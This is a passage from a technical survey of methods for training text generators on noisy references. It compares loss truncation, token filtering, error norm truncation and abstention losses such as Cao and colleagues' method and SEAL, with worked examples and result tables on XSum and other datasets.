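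In *RISAN*, Kalra, Shah and Manwani (2021) prove that the minimum of their loss, which is made of two sigmoids, follows Chow's rule, but they support its robustness to noise only with experiments. With 20% of labels corrupted, and when the networks rarely abstained, theirs were at least 6 to 7 points more accurate than the DAC and another abstaining network. With 40% corrupted, the lead was about 10 points on cats and dogs and 5 on cars and trucks. The DAC's reliance on entropy does no harm in two-class tasks like these, so its lower accuracy is more likely due to its weaker resistance to wrong labels.

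Some consistency proofs cover noisy training labels, but they are for classifiers that always answer. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) shows that any of the usual surrogate losses can recover the best classifier for clean labels if each example is given a suitable weight. It also shows how to estimate the noise rates that the weights require. The proof assumes that the chance of a label flip depends only on the class, so it doesn't cover noise like that in the smudged photographs.

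## What happens when high-loss text is simply discarded?

Loss truncation skips the fraction δ of training sequences with the highest loss and trains on the rest as usual, so it needs no extra output or abstention penalty. This helps only if high loss goes with bad references. Among the Gigaword headlines that Kang and Hashimoto classified by hand, more than 80% of those with a loss above 40 contained facts missing from the article. At lower losses, headlines with and without such facts overlap.

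### Why the log loss is so sensitive to bad references

If a model gives zero probability to even one reference, its average log loss is infinite. A model trained to minimise log loss must therefore give some probability to every reference, including those with invented facts. Kang and Hashimoto illustrate the problem by fitting a single bell curve to two separate clusters of points, one of good references and one of bad ones. The curve with the lowest log loss peaks between the clusters, where there is hardly any data. Picking only the most probable output doesn't help, because that output is at the peak.

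They would prefer a model whose text nobody can tell apart from human text. Total variation distance (TV) measures how close a model comes to this. Suppose a judge reads a headline that is equally likely to come from a person or from the model, and guesses which. If the best possible judge is wrong with probability e, then

TV = 1 − 2e

The distance is 0 if the judge can only guess at random and 1 if the judge is always right. Replacing 2% of the references with nonsense changes the distance by at most 0.02, however low a probability the model assigns to the nonsense.

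TV is hard to minimise directly, but the log loss provides an upper limit on it through Pinsker's inequality:

TV² ≤ ½·KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the model's average log loss minus the lowest average that any model could reach. Now remove a fraction δ of the references and write KL_δ for the divergence on the rest. Removing them shifts the distribution of references by at most δ in total variation, so

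TV ≤ √(½·KL_δ) + δ

Squaring both sides and rounding up gives the bound that Kang and Hashimoto state:

TV² ≤ ½·KL_δ + 2δ + δ²

Suppose a model reproduces 90% of the references perfectly and gives the other 10% no probability. The true total variation distance is 0.1, but KL is infinite, so Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound. If we drop that 10% (δ = 0.1), KL_δ is zero and the bound becomes √(δ² + 2δ), or about 0.46. The bound before squaring is 0.1, which equals the true distance.

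When δ is above 0.41, the stated bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, so it guarantees nothing at δ = 0.6, the value used in the main experiment. The version before squaring still applies there, but it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.6.

Both bounds hold no matter which references are removed. Trying every subset is infeasible, so Kang and Hashimoto drop the references with the highest loss, which lowers the average log loss the most.

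### The procedure and its results

Training has three steps:

1. Train on all the data with the ordinary log loss. On Gigaword this took the first 100,000 of 200,000 updates.
2. Keep the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the value that a fraction δ of them exceed. Update this threshold every 10,000 examples.
3. In each batch, set the loss of every sequence above the threshold to zero and update the model on the others.

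The first step has the same purpose as the DAC's warm-up. It also lets the model learn grammar and style from headlines that it will later skip. A skipped headline can return to training only if learning from other headlines brings its loss below the threshold. Under the DAC loss, by contrast, the label's score keeps rising while the model abstains.

Out of every 100 headlines, truncation with δ = 0.6 drops 60, but only 35 contain unsupported facts. Even if it dropped all 35, it would also drop 25 of the 65 sound ones.

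Kang and Hashimoto measured the results with HUSE, which estimates 1 − TV from human ratings and the model's probabilities. Truncation raised the HUSE score from 0.55 to 0.58. Its quality component rose from 0.58 to 0.70, while its diversity component fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

Crowd workers also rated how much of each headline's information appeared in the article. The truncated model scored 3.79, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model using beam search, a standard method for finding highly probable text. Human headlines scored only 3.63, since many of them contain unsupported facts.

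But the score of 3.79 also depended on rejection sampling, which generated many headlines from the model trained with truncation and picked one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. Kang and Hashimoto did not have workers rate that model without rejection sampling, or the ordinary model with it, so we can't tell how much truncation contributed. Rejection sampling also cut the diversity score from 0.88 to 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 for beam search.

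### A few bad words in a good sentence

Discarding the whole Microsoft headline because of the word "Thursday" also discards its eight usable words. In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021), Goyal, Xu and colleagues therefore dropped individual tokens instead of whole examples. They fine-tuned BART, a pretrained text generator, on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. About 70% of XSum's training summaries contain hallucinated content. After 5,000 ordinary training steps, they trained for another 5,000 while ignoring the half of the tokens with the highest loss.

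An automatic factuality checker found errors in fewer of this model's summaries than in those of an ordinary model, and its summaries were about as abstractive. Dropping whole summaries with a high average loss did not improve factuality. Goyal and colleagues suggest that averaging hides the errors, since a 20-word summary may have only three or four wrong words. For example, if sixteen correct words have a loss of 1 nat each and four wrong words have a loss of 4 nats each, the average is 1.6 nats. A correct summary with slightly unusual wording could easily have the same average.

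Token-level truncation also misses some unsupported text. It tends to drop the token where an unsupported claim begins, but the model still learns how to continue the claim. For example, one reference gives the rugby player Jack Lam's full name and the end date of his contract, but the article mentions neither his first name nor the date. The procedure correctly dropped "Jack", "until" and "2018". It also dropped "flank", the first piece of the unsupported word "flanker", but kept "er" because it is easy to predict after "flank".

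For two other datasets, Goyal and colleagues did the reverse and dropped low-loss tokens, because the model copied too much from the article and copied words reach a low loss early in training. With those tokens dropped from training, the model's summaries contained about as much copied text as the references. They did not combine this method with dropping high-loss tokens, which had a different aim.

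A model that copies more from its source makes fewer errors, so any gain in factuality needs a check for copying. Goyal and colleagues report that *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) found that most earlier methods improved factuality but made the output less abstractive.

### When noisy references do not have a higher loss

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested the assumption that noisy references have higher loss, on five datasets for summarising or simplifying text. They counted a reference as noisy if it contained a name, number, date or medical condition that was missing from the source. Before fine-tuning, noisy and clean references had practically the same loss. After one epoch, the noisy ones had a higher loss, but the difference was often small (0.134 against 0.112 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.049 against 0.043 on XSum). The two groups overlap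 so much that no threshold can separate them.

The difference was larger for the names, numbers and dates themselves. On ASSET, a set of simplified sentences, unsupported names, numbers and dates had an average loss of 3.39, compared with 0.30 for supported ones. Most words in a reference are of other kinds, so the total loss obscures this difference. Flores and Cohan's "fine-grained" truncation therefore adds up the loss over only the name, number and date tokens, and drops the whole reference if the sum is too high.

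The table shows the percentage of items with at least one unsupported name, number, date or condition. The second column is for human references and the others are for model outputs. "Sentence deletion" removes every reference sentence with an unsupported detail before training, without using the loss.

| Dataset | Human references | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Fine-grained truncation | Sentence deletion |
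|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 68 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 42.1 |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 80 | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| ASSET (general sentences) | 14 | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 74 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 |
| XSum (news) | 83 | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 70.0 |

Ordinary loss truncation reduced hallucination on all five datasets, though only slightly on three. The fine-grained version did better on two and worse on three.

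Fine-grained truncation had its best result on Cochrane, where it more than halved the hallucination rate that ordinary truncation left. Many Cochrane references give a date up to which the evidence is current, although the source has no such date, and the ordinary model learned to make dates up. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because ROUGE, which measures overlap with the reference, fell from 37.6 to 21.8, and an automatic question-answering measure of faithfulness fell from 0.523 to 0.446. The model may have lowered its hallucination rate simply by mentioning fewer names and dates.

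On XSum, unsupported items in noisy references had a lower average loss after one epoch (0.95) than supported ones (1.35), the opposite of what discarding high-loss text relies on. This may be because Flores and Cohan started from a version of BART already fine-tuned on XSum, which had had time to learn the dataset's invented details. The MNIST experiments of Baygorrea and Gomes show that loss becomes a poorer guide as memorisation proceeds.

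Sentence deletion avoids this problem by comparing the reference with its source. On CNN/DailyMail, it cut the rate to 32%, far below either kind of truncation. However, the evaluation favours sentence deletion, because Flores and Cohan use the same check to delete sentences and to score the outputs.

### Was the model sure of another word?

A token can have a high loss because it is wrong or because many words would fit. Suppose a training text continues "The capital of France is" with "Lyon". The model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.02 and "Paris" 0.98. Another text continues "She bought a new" with "kettle", and the model gives "kettle" and 49 other words 0.02 each. Both tokens have a loss of 3.9 nats, so loss truncation treats them the same, although only "Lyon" looks like an error.

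Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, use the rest of the predicted distribution to separate such cases. They calculate the error norm, the distance between the model's prediction and a perfect prediction of the label:

error norm = √((1 − p)² + Σ q_k²)

Here p is the probability of the label and the q_k are the probabilities of the other tokens. For "Lyon" this is √(0.98² + 0.98²) = 1.39, close to the maximum of √2, or 1.41. For "kettle" it is √(0.98² + 49 × 0.02²) = 0.99. The values differ because, once squared, one large probability contributes much more than many small ones with the same sum. Without the squares, the measure would be 2(1 − p) and would rank tokens exactly as the loss does.

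Li and colleagues tried error-norm thresholds of 1.35, 1.38 and 1.4. Even the lowest threshold removes a token only if the model gives some other token a probability above 0.9. An untrained model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, so every error norm is close to 1 and the threshold removes nothing, which gives the method a built-in warm-up. Li and colleagues also tested a version that removes the 10% of tokens with the highest error norm.

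The DAC loss would lead to the opposite choice here, because its best abstention probability, r, rises with the entropy of the labels. With α = 1, the best r after "She bought a new" is 0.74 if the next words really are that varied. The best r is zero after "The capital of France is", where almost every training text has "Paris". A text generator trained with an abstention loss therefore risks abstaining wherever language is varied, whether or not the references are wrong.

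Li and colleagues tested robustness by training English–French translation models on a million sentence pairs, plus pairs whose "French" side was a copy of the English. The table gives the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, for the version that removes a fixed 10% of tokens.

| Copied pairs added, relative to the clean data | Log loss | Loss truncation | Error norm truncation |
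|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.5 | 36.5 | 36.7 |
| 10% | 34.9 | 33.2 | 33.3 |
| 20% | 33.2 | 32.5 | 33.8 |
| 30% | 30.6 | 31.5 | 33.3 |
| 40% | 31.0 | 31.4 | 33.1 |
| 50% | 28.6 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

Error norm truncation prevented about half of the damage at the highest noise level, but at 10% noise both kinds of truncation did worse than ordinary training. When the noise came from shuffling the words in the added French sentences instead, it did little harm. At 50% noise, the model trained normally scored 35.5 and the one trained with error norm truncation scored 36.4.

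The methods in the table differ in both the measure they use and the unit they drop, since loss truncation drops sentences and error norm truncation drops tokens. A separate experiment used each measure to remove whole sentences. With 60% of the data removed, selecting by error norm scored 0.88 BLEU higher than selecting by loss and 2.43 higher than selecting at random, so the error norm seems to be the better signal. Li and colleagues also marked the unsupported words in the annotated Gigaword headlines and found that supported and unsupported words overlapped less in error norm than in loss.

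Error norm truncation has a smaller advantage over loss truncation on ordinary data. When GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, was trained on Wikipedia articles, its perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) was 25.88 without truncation, 24.64 with loss truncation and 24.30 with error norm truncation. Loss truncation, the older method, achieved most of the gain.

### Dropping tokens when fine-tuning language models

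Recent work applies token filtering to supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained language model learns from example answers. The aim has widened from removing false tokens to removing any that harm training more than they help it.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, try to teach a model a new task without making it worse at others. Before training, they run the model once over the data and mask every answer token with a perplexity above 2.5, so it adds nothing to the loss. A perplexity above 2.5 means a probability below 0.4, which is close to the 0.37 below which the DAC abstains at α = 1. The masking removes about 20 to 24% of the tokens.

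Two models were fine-tuned on either MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, or MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows the percentage change in score from the original model. The other tasks cover mathematics, programming, database queries and science questions.

| Model | Trained on | Other tasks, all tokens | Other tasks, masked | Trained task, all tokens | Trained task, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
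| Gemma 2, 2B | MBPP | −38.2 | +0.4 | −21.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | MATH | −36.7 | −2.9 | −22.8 | +7.8 |
| Llama 3, 8B | MBPP | −34.7 | −0.2 | −2.2 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3, 8B | MATH | −14.1 | −0.3 | −17.8 | +6.4 |

Masking almost eliminated the forgetting. It also gave better results on the trained task than ordinary fine-tuning, although ordinary fine-tuning had made the models worse at that task. The masked tokens came from reference solutions that Wu and colleagues treat as ground truth. Most of these tokens were presumably correct, but the model would have worded the solutions differently. Wu and colleagues attribute the benefit to smaller changes in the model's weights. An improvement from discarding high-loss tokens therefore does not show that the tokens were wrong.

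Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, treat the choice of tokens as a label-noise problem, but they count a token as noise if it is uninformative as well as if it is harmful. They fine-tune a copy of the base model on a fifth of the data and score each remaining token by how much its loss fell:

score = loss under the base model − loss under the fine-tuned copy

The method scores each token by how much its loss falls, then keeps the 60% with the highest scores. Suppose the loss falls from 0.05 to 0.04 for a common word, from 4.6 to 4.5 for an arbitrary error, and from 4.6 to 1.5 for a useful technical term. The scores are 0.01, 0.1 and 3.1, so only the technical term stands out, although it started with the same loss as the error. An error that follows a pattern would also score well, because the copy of the model used for scoring learns from uncleaned data.

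Llama 3.2 3B averaged 49.9 over seven benchmarks when trained on all tokens, 49.4 on a random 60% and 52.0 on the selected 60%. Updating the fine-tuned copy during training raised the average to 53.0. The gains were 2.5 points on a larger Llama model and about 1 on Mistral 7B. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, the 3B model's score fell from 57.3 to 56.2 as the updating continued. Pang and colleagues expect this where the fine-tuned copy selects tokens poorly, since its mistakes then affect the next round of selection.

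The method of Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Token-Level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-Tuning Datasets*, does not remove high-loss tokens at all. It masks a token if any of three conditions holds:

- The base model already gives the token a probability above 95%.
- The token receives unusually little attention from the base model, a sign that it matters little for the answer.
- The token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, is far from the average for the task.

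Across ten set-ups with models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) was 37.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, 41.0% with token cleaning and 45.7% with this filter. On PubMedQA (medical research questions), the averages were 30.4%, 33.7% and 37.1%, respectively. On six combinations of model and task, masking only the predictable tokens raised the average from 30.7% to 34.5%, and using all three conditions together raised it to 40.1%.

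The large benefit of masking predictable tokens is surprising, because each has a pull of less than 0.05 on its own score. Even twenty of them together pull less than one implausible token does. The baselines are also uneven, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scoring 13.6% on PubMedQA after ordinary fine-tuning and a 3-billion-parameter one scoring 35.5%. Part of the gain may therefore come from fixing training runs that had gone badly.

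Researchers also disagree about tokens where the model is undecided. Error norm truncation keeps them, but *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) masks them, along with tokens where the model's prediction has moved far from a reference model's. Liu, Sun and colleagues fine-tune on a small dataset before reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own answers. They want fine-tuning to preserve the model's range of possible answers, and they report better results after reinforcement learning.

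*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) is closer to error norm truncation. It identifies "confident conflicts", tokens to which the model gives a low probability while confidently predicting another, as a main cause of forgetting. These tokens are often specific names or noise in the data. But masking them also discards useful training signal, as *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) points out. If a country has elected a new president since pretraining, the model still gives the old name a high probability, so the correct new name looks the same as an error.

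## How is an abstention class added to a language model's loss?

Cao and colleagues keep doubtful tokens in training rather than filtering them out, and they give the model an extra output for these tokens. The model can still use this output when it generates new text.

### The loss, token by token

Cao and colleagues start with BART-large, the larger version of the text generator that Goyal and colleagues used, and add one output to its vocabulary. At position t of a reference summary, the model reads the article and the reference's earlier tokens and computes a softmax over the enlarged vocabulary. Let r_t be the probability of the new output, p_t the probability of the reference's next token, and ℓ_t = log((1 − r_t)/p_t) the renormalised loss. The loss of the whole summary is the DAC loss summed over its positions:

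L = Σ [(1 − r_t)·ℓ_t + α·log(1/(1 − r_t))]

In the earlier Microsoft headline example, the model gives probability 0.5 to each of the first eight words and 0.01 to "Thursday", for a total log loss of 10.2 nats. With α = 1 and the best r at every position, the loss on the first eight words doesn't change, because their ℓ of 0.69 is below α. "Thursday" gets r = 0.78 and its loss falls from 4.6 to 2.5, which lowers the total to 8.1. The model therefore trains on the eight usable words at full weight and on the invented one at about a fifth of that weight.

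To train such a model:

1. Mark the position of every entity (names, dates, amounts of money and so on) in the reference summaries.
2. Train with r_t fixed at zero for the first steps, as a warm-up on the ordinary log loss.
3. Then apply the abstention loss at the marked positions and keep the log loss everywhere else.

Cao and colleagues trained on the 204,045 article–summary pairs in XSum's training set for 20,000 steps, with α = 1 and a learning rate of 0.00003, raising the learning rate gradually over the first 500 steps. This warm-up is separate from the one in step 2. The training command in their code, *rej-summ*, also uses label smoothing, which moves a tenth of the target probability from the reference's token to the rest of the vocabulary. The formula above leaves out label smoothing.

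α stays constant, with no schedule or controller to adjust it, although Thulasidasan and colleagues found that a constant α eventually makes a network abstain on everything or nothing. A constant α probably works here because training is short. The published command allows at most three passes through the data, compared with 200 in the smudged-image experiment, so the model has little time to memorise individual summaries.

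Abstention starts slowly when r is small, and r may be tiny when tens of thousands of outputs share the softmax. Adam, the optimiser Cao and colleagues use, probably helps because it divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. The weights of the new output can then move at a normal pace even if their gradients are small.

### Why only entities?

The restriction deals with the "kettle" problem, in which the DAC loss favours abstention wherever many words would fit. With α = 1, three equally suitable words are enough, since log 3 is about 1.10, which exceeds α. Applying the loss to every token would also make later generation less varied, because a generator that avoids high abstention probabilities would fall back on stock phrases.

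Cao and colleagues give essentially this reason on their code page. Uncertainty about a token can come from both the facts and the choice of wording, but for entities it comes mainly from the facts. For example, if an article names one chief executive, there are few ways to write that name in a summary.

The restriction is rough, because some entities are also a matter of choice and some unsupported words are not entities. A summary of an article about a Manchester research centre, for example, could name the city, the university or the hospital first. In the summary about the rugby player Jack Lam, the mask would probably cover his name and the date but not "flanker", so the model would still learn that word under the ordinary log loss.

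The mask also depends on the reference's next token, which determines whether a position counts as an entity, but the model computes r without access to that token. After "has been awarded", one reference may continue with a sum of money and another with "a grant". If the abstention output stays in the softmax at unmarked positions, the log loss there pushes r towards zero, so the model learns an intermediate value of r for such contexts. Abstention should therefore be clearest where an entity is nearly certain to follow, such as after a pound sign.

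### The missing £12.8 million

An article in XSum's test set describes a new cancer research centre in Manchester. It names the partners, gives the number of additional researchers the centre will house (150), and quotes a hospital's chief executive on what "the funding" will make possible. It doesn't give the amount of funding, but the reference summary reports a "£12.8m funding boost from the government".

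Ordinary BART has learned from many such references to give a sum when a story is about funding. Its six best candidates all begin "The University of Manchester has been awarded" and differ only in the amount: £3.5m, £1.3m, £1.2m, £1.5m, £5m and £4.5m. None of these amounts appears in the article or matches the reference.

The model trained with the abstention loss starts the same way. When Cao and colleagues let it output its most probable token at each step, including the abstention token, it writes "has been awarded £", outputs the abstention token where the number should be, and continues with "m to help fund its new cancer research centre".

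The model did not train on this test article, so it must have learned from other articles to recognize a missing sum. Suppose that in training, the model gives the right figure a probability of 0.9 when the article states the amount. Then ℓ is 0.1 and the best r is zero. When the article gives no amount and twenty figures are about equally plausible, the entropy is 3.0 nats and the best r is 0.67. The input shows whether the article contains a suitable number, so this is structured noise, like the smudge on the photographs.

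The "m" after the abstention token is a leftover like the "er" in "flanker". It is easy to predict after a pound sign and a figure, so the model learns it even from references where it abstains on the figure.

### Steering generation away from doubtful places

In normal use, the model never outputs the abstention token, because a summary with missing words is of little use to a reader. At each step, it divides the probabilities of the ordinary tokens by 1 − r, where r is the probability of the abstention token, so that they sum to one.

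On its own, this step throws the warning away. If r is 0.9 and "3.5" has a probability of 0.03, dividing by 0.1 gives "3.5" a probability of 0.3, and the model looks fairly confident. Cao and colleagues bring the warning back as a penalty on the finished text. For a candidate y with n tokens, the score is

score = log p(y) − λ·(1/n)·Σ log(1/(1 − r_t))

where log p(y) is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens after the division. The penalty has the same form as the one in the training loss, averaged over the candidate. The weight λ sets how much probability the model should give up for a safer text.

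XSum summaries generated this way have about 18 words, so this example uses two candidates of 18 tokens each. Candidate A has a log probability of −4.0 and one token with r = 0.9, while candidate B has −4.4 and one token with r = 0.05. All their other tokens have r = 0. The penalties before weighting are 2.30/18 = 0.128 for A and 0.051/18 = 0.003 for B.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
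| 0 | −4.00 | −4.40 | A |
| 2 | −4.26 | −4.41 | A |
| 5 | −4.64 | −4.41 | B |

The choice changes at λ = 3.2. Averaging makes the penalty mild, because seventeen safe tokens dilute a single very doubtful one. In a text twice as long, λ would have to be twice as large to have the same effect. Cao and colleagues also propose a variant that uses the largest value of log(1/(1 − r_t)) in the text instead of the average. In the example, this makes the penalties 2.30 and 0.05, and the choice is B for any λ above 0.18. Another option is to raise each logarithm to a power k, which increases the penalty for very high r relative to moderate r. With k = 2 and the average, the choice is already B at λ = 2. The main experiments use the average with k = 1.

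One limitation is that the penalty is the same for every possible token at position t, because the model computes r_t before it chooses the token. After "has been awarded £", £3.5m, £1.3m and the true £12.8m all receive the same penalty. If the trained model's beam contained only candidates like BART's six, the penalty on the number would not change their order.

The penalty can help only by favouring a text that never reaches the pound sign. A beam search of size six extends six partial texts at once and keeps the six best-scoring continuations at every step. If one of them has different wording that avoids the doubtful position, it can outscore the others when they reach it. In the Manchester example, the search produces a sentence saying that details of the new centre "have been revealed", with no mention of money. A model that keeps only one text, choosing the most probable token at each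 step, gets no benefit, because adding the same amount to the penalty of every next token cannot change which one is best.

### Declining to learn true facts

The closest successor to this method is SEAL (selective abstention learning), which Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* for fine-tuning language models to answer questions. The training answers they want the model to resist are mostly correct. Their example is a question about the occupation of Javier Alva Orlandini, a Peruvian politician. If the pretrained model has never learned who he is, nothing in the question or in what the model knows supports the correct answer, "politician", and training on it may teach the model to state occupations for people it knows nothing about.

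SEAL also adds a rejection token, but it uses a different loss. Let p be the probability of the correct token and p_max that of the model's most probable token. SEAL moves a share a of the training target from the correct token to the rejection token:

a = τ·(1 − p/p_max)

L = −(1 − a)·log p − a·log r

The value of a is zero when the model already gives the correct token the highest probability, and approaches its cap τ (0.5 in the main experiments) when the model gives another token a much higher probability. A second term, −log(1 − r), penalises abstention wherever the model can predict the token correctly. When Huang and colleagues removed this term, accuracy fell for all three models they tested.

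SEAL's main loss has the same form as the one in *Self-Adaptive Training*, except that the target comes from the current prediction instead of a running average. It also handles ordinary variety much better than the DAC loss does. In the earlier example, "Lyon" and "kettle" each have a probability of 0.02. The DAC loss leaves "Lyon" almost its whole pull of 0.98 and cuts that of "kettle" to about 0.25. SEAL halves the pull towards "Lyon" to 0.49, because the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98. "Kettle" keeps its full pull, because it is as probable as any other word and a is therefore zero.

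This is probably why SEAL can train on every token of the answer without an entity mask. It can still assign some of the target to abstention when the label is fine. If one word has a probability of 0.6 and forty other acceptable words have 0.01 each, the label will be one of the forty 40% of the time, and *a* will then be close to 0.5. On average, about a fifth of the target goes to abstention.

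SEAL also suppresses a label less than the DAC can. With a treated as fixed in each step, the update raises the label's score in proportion to 1 − a − p. Since p_max cannot exceed one, a is at most τ·(1 − p), so with τ = 0.5 the increase is at least half what it would be under the log loss. The model will still learn the unfamiliar fact, given enough training.

### Does the training or the search do the work?

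Huang and colleagues built 10,000 short question-answer pairs and 2,000 long ones from Wikipedia and fine-tuned three models on them. They generated text with Cao and colleagues' penalty, using λ = 1 and a beam of eight. The table gives the average accuracy on four sets of short questions and the FActScore of biographies the models wrote. FActScore is the proportion of individual claims that Wikipedia supports. "Discarding" means fine-tuning only on examples whose facts the model had probably learned already, judged by its own answers for short questions and by the popularity of the Wikipedia page for long ones.

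| Model | Test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Discarding | SEAL, no beam search | SEAL, penalised beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | Short questions | 36.7 | 35.2 | 37.2 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3, 8B | Biographies | 33.1 | 25.0 | 28.2 | 27.4 | 29.8 |
| Mistral, 7B | Short questions | 33.6 | 30.5 | 31.8 | 31.5 | 32.4 |
| Mistral, 7B | Biographies | 29.9 | 18.1 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 21.7 |
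| Mistral Nemo, 12B | Short questions | 40.1 | 37.1 | 37.5 | 37.8 | 38.9 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12B | Biographies | 32.3 | 28.1 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

SEAL leads only when it uses its penalised beam search. Without it, SEAL does about as well as discarding, slightly better in some rows and worse in others. All the other methods used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, so SEAL's lead may come partly from searching more widely and not from the abstention probabilities. A fair comparison would also give the other models a beam of eight. On biographies, fine-tuning still increases the share of unsupported claims in every model.

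In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) retested SEAL without beam search, as a baseline for their own method. They trained on general chat data and averaged the scores from three tests of factual accuracy. SEAL scored 73.0 against 74.0 for ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen3 4B, 75.0 against 73.0 on Qwen3 8B, and 71.4 against 71.5 on Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the penalty at each step, but the published formula cannot change which token comes next unless there are several candidates to compare. The scores therefore show the effect of the training loss alone, which was inconsistent across models. Results also varied for a method that discards unfamiliar examples. It beat SEAL by 1.4 points on Qwen3 4B, matched it on Qwen3 8B and lost by 4.3 on Llama.

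SEAL's training does seem to produce a usable warning signal. Huang and colleagues took 500 questions, half of which Llama 3 could answer, and rewrote them as sentences that break off just before the answer. r was below 0.1 for 75% of the questions Llama 3 could answer, and the rejection token was among the model's three most probable tokens for 78% of the rest.

That signal can also trigger a refusal. When the model outputs the rejection token, Huang and colleagues replace everything generated so far with a statement that the model is not sure. Raising τ makes the model refuse more of the questions it can't answer, but somewhat lowers its accuracy on those it can. Greedy decoding is enough for refusal, because the model only has to detect a gap in its knowledge, not search for a continuation that avoids it.

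### Other text models

Few others have added an abstention output to a text generator. In a review of methods that teach models to decline questions, *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lists only two with a dedicated rejection token, SEAL and *I Don't Know* (2024), the second of which trains an "I don't know" token on pretraining text. Most of the rest train the model to write a refusal in ordinary words. This requires deciding beforehand which questions the model doesn't know, and An and colleagues point out that this creates label noise, for instance when a lucky guess makes an unknown question look known.

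Cao and colleagues suggested machine translation and document-based dialogue as further uses for their loss, but nothing comparable seems to have appeared for either. The closest method in image description is *Generate, but Verify* (2025), which trains a model to put one marker before each key phrase and another after it to label the phrase as trustworthy or untrustworthy. Tokens inside phrases marked untrustworthy have zero weight in the loss, so the model learns to flag such phrases without learning to produce them. This method relies on training data that already identify the phrases the image does not support. An abstention loss is easier to apply because it doesn't require such labels, but it has to identify unsupported text from the model's own errors and is more likely to get it wrong.

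## What does abstaining gain over discarding?

Cao and colleagues think abstention has advantages over truncation. It keeps every reference in training, so the model loses no usable text. It also lets the model learn which contexts tend to lead to unsupported claims and use this when generating text. They tested these claims on XSum, using only BART.

### The XSum comparison

Each model summarised 3,000 test articles, using a beam search of size six. Cao and colleagues scored the summaries on these measures:

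- FactCC is the percentage of summaries accepted by a classifier that learned from artificially corrupted sentences.
- DAE is the percentage accepted by a classifier that learned from errors people had marked in generated summaries.
- The entity hallucination rate is the percentage of entities that EntFA, an automatic judge, considers both unsupported and untrue.
- Novel word pairs are the percentage of adjacent word pairs that do not occur in the article. A low value means more copying.
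- ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words with the human reference.

| Training | FactCC | DAE | Entity hallucination rate | Novel word pairs | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.8 | 34.6 | 17.2 | 74.5 | 45.1 |
| Sentence truncation, δ = 0.7 | 25.5 | 38.8 | 15.9 | 73.2 | 42.7 |
| Token truncation, δ = 0.5 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 17.8 | 73.3 | 42.2 |
| Token truncation, δ = 0.7 | 27.2 | 41.7 | 19.9 | 71.3 | 35.5 |
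| Reinforcement learning | 24.0 | 40.8 | 7.5 | 74.1 | 43.0 |
| Abstention loss alone | 26.1 | 39.1 | 13.5 | 75.6 | 45.1 |
| Abstention loss, λ = 2 | 29.3 | 42.6 | 11.5 | 76.2 | 43.4 |
| Abstention loss, λ = 3 | 30.4 | 42.3 | 11.9 | 76.4 | 42.5 |
| Abstention loss, λ = 5 | 32.3 | 43.4 | 10.8 | 76.9 | 41.4 |

Without the decoding penalty, the abstention loss does about as well on FactCC and DAE as sentence truncation at δ = 0.7. With 3,000 articles, a gap of less than about 2.5 points could easily be chance. But truncation lowers ROUGE-1 by 2.4 points and makes the model copy more. The abstention loss doesn't lower ROUGE-1, and it slightly reduces copying, so its gain in factuality doesn't come from copying.

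Most of abstention's lead over sentence truncation comes from the decoding penalty. At λ = 5, abstention leads by 6.8 points on FactCC and 4.6 on DAE, of which the loss alone accounts for 0.6 and 0.3. ROUGE-1 falls as λ rises, and at λ = 3 it is close to that of sentence truncation, which makes the comparison fairer. At that setting, abstention leads by 4.9 points on FactCC and 3.5 on DAE.

Token truncation at δ = 0.7 comes closest on DAE but does much worse on other measures. ROUGE-1 drops to 35.5, and the entity hallucination rate is higher than with ordinary training. This model also copies the most, which may improve its scores from the two sentence classifiers.

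The reinforcement-learning baseline makes the fewest entity errors, at 7.5% against 10.8% for abstention at λ = 5. It penalises the model for entities in the references that EntFA classifies as untrue. EntFA also scores the summaries, which Cao and colleagues suspect explains the result. On FactCC, this baseline scores only 1.2 points above ordinary training.

### How far to trust the scores

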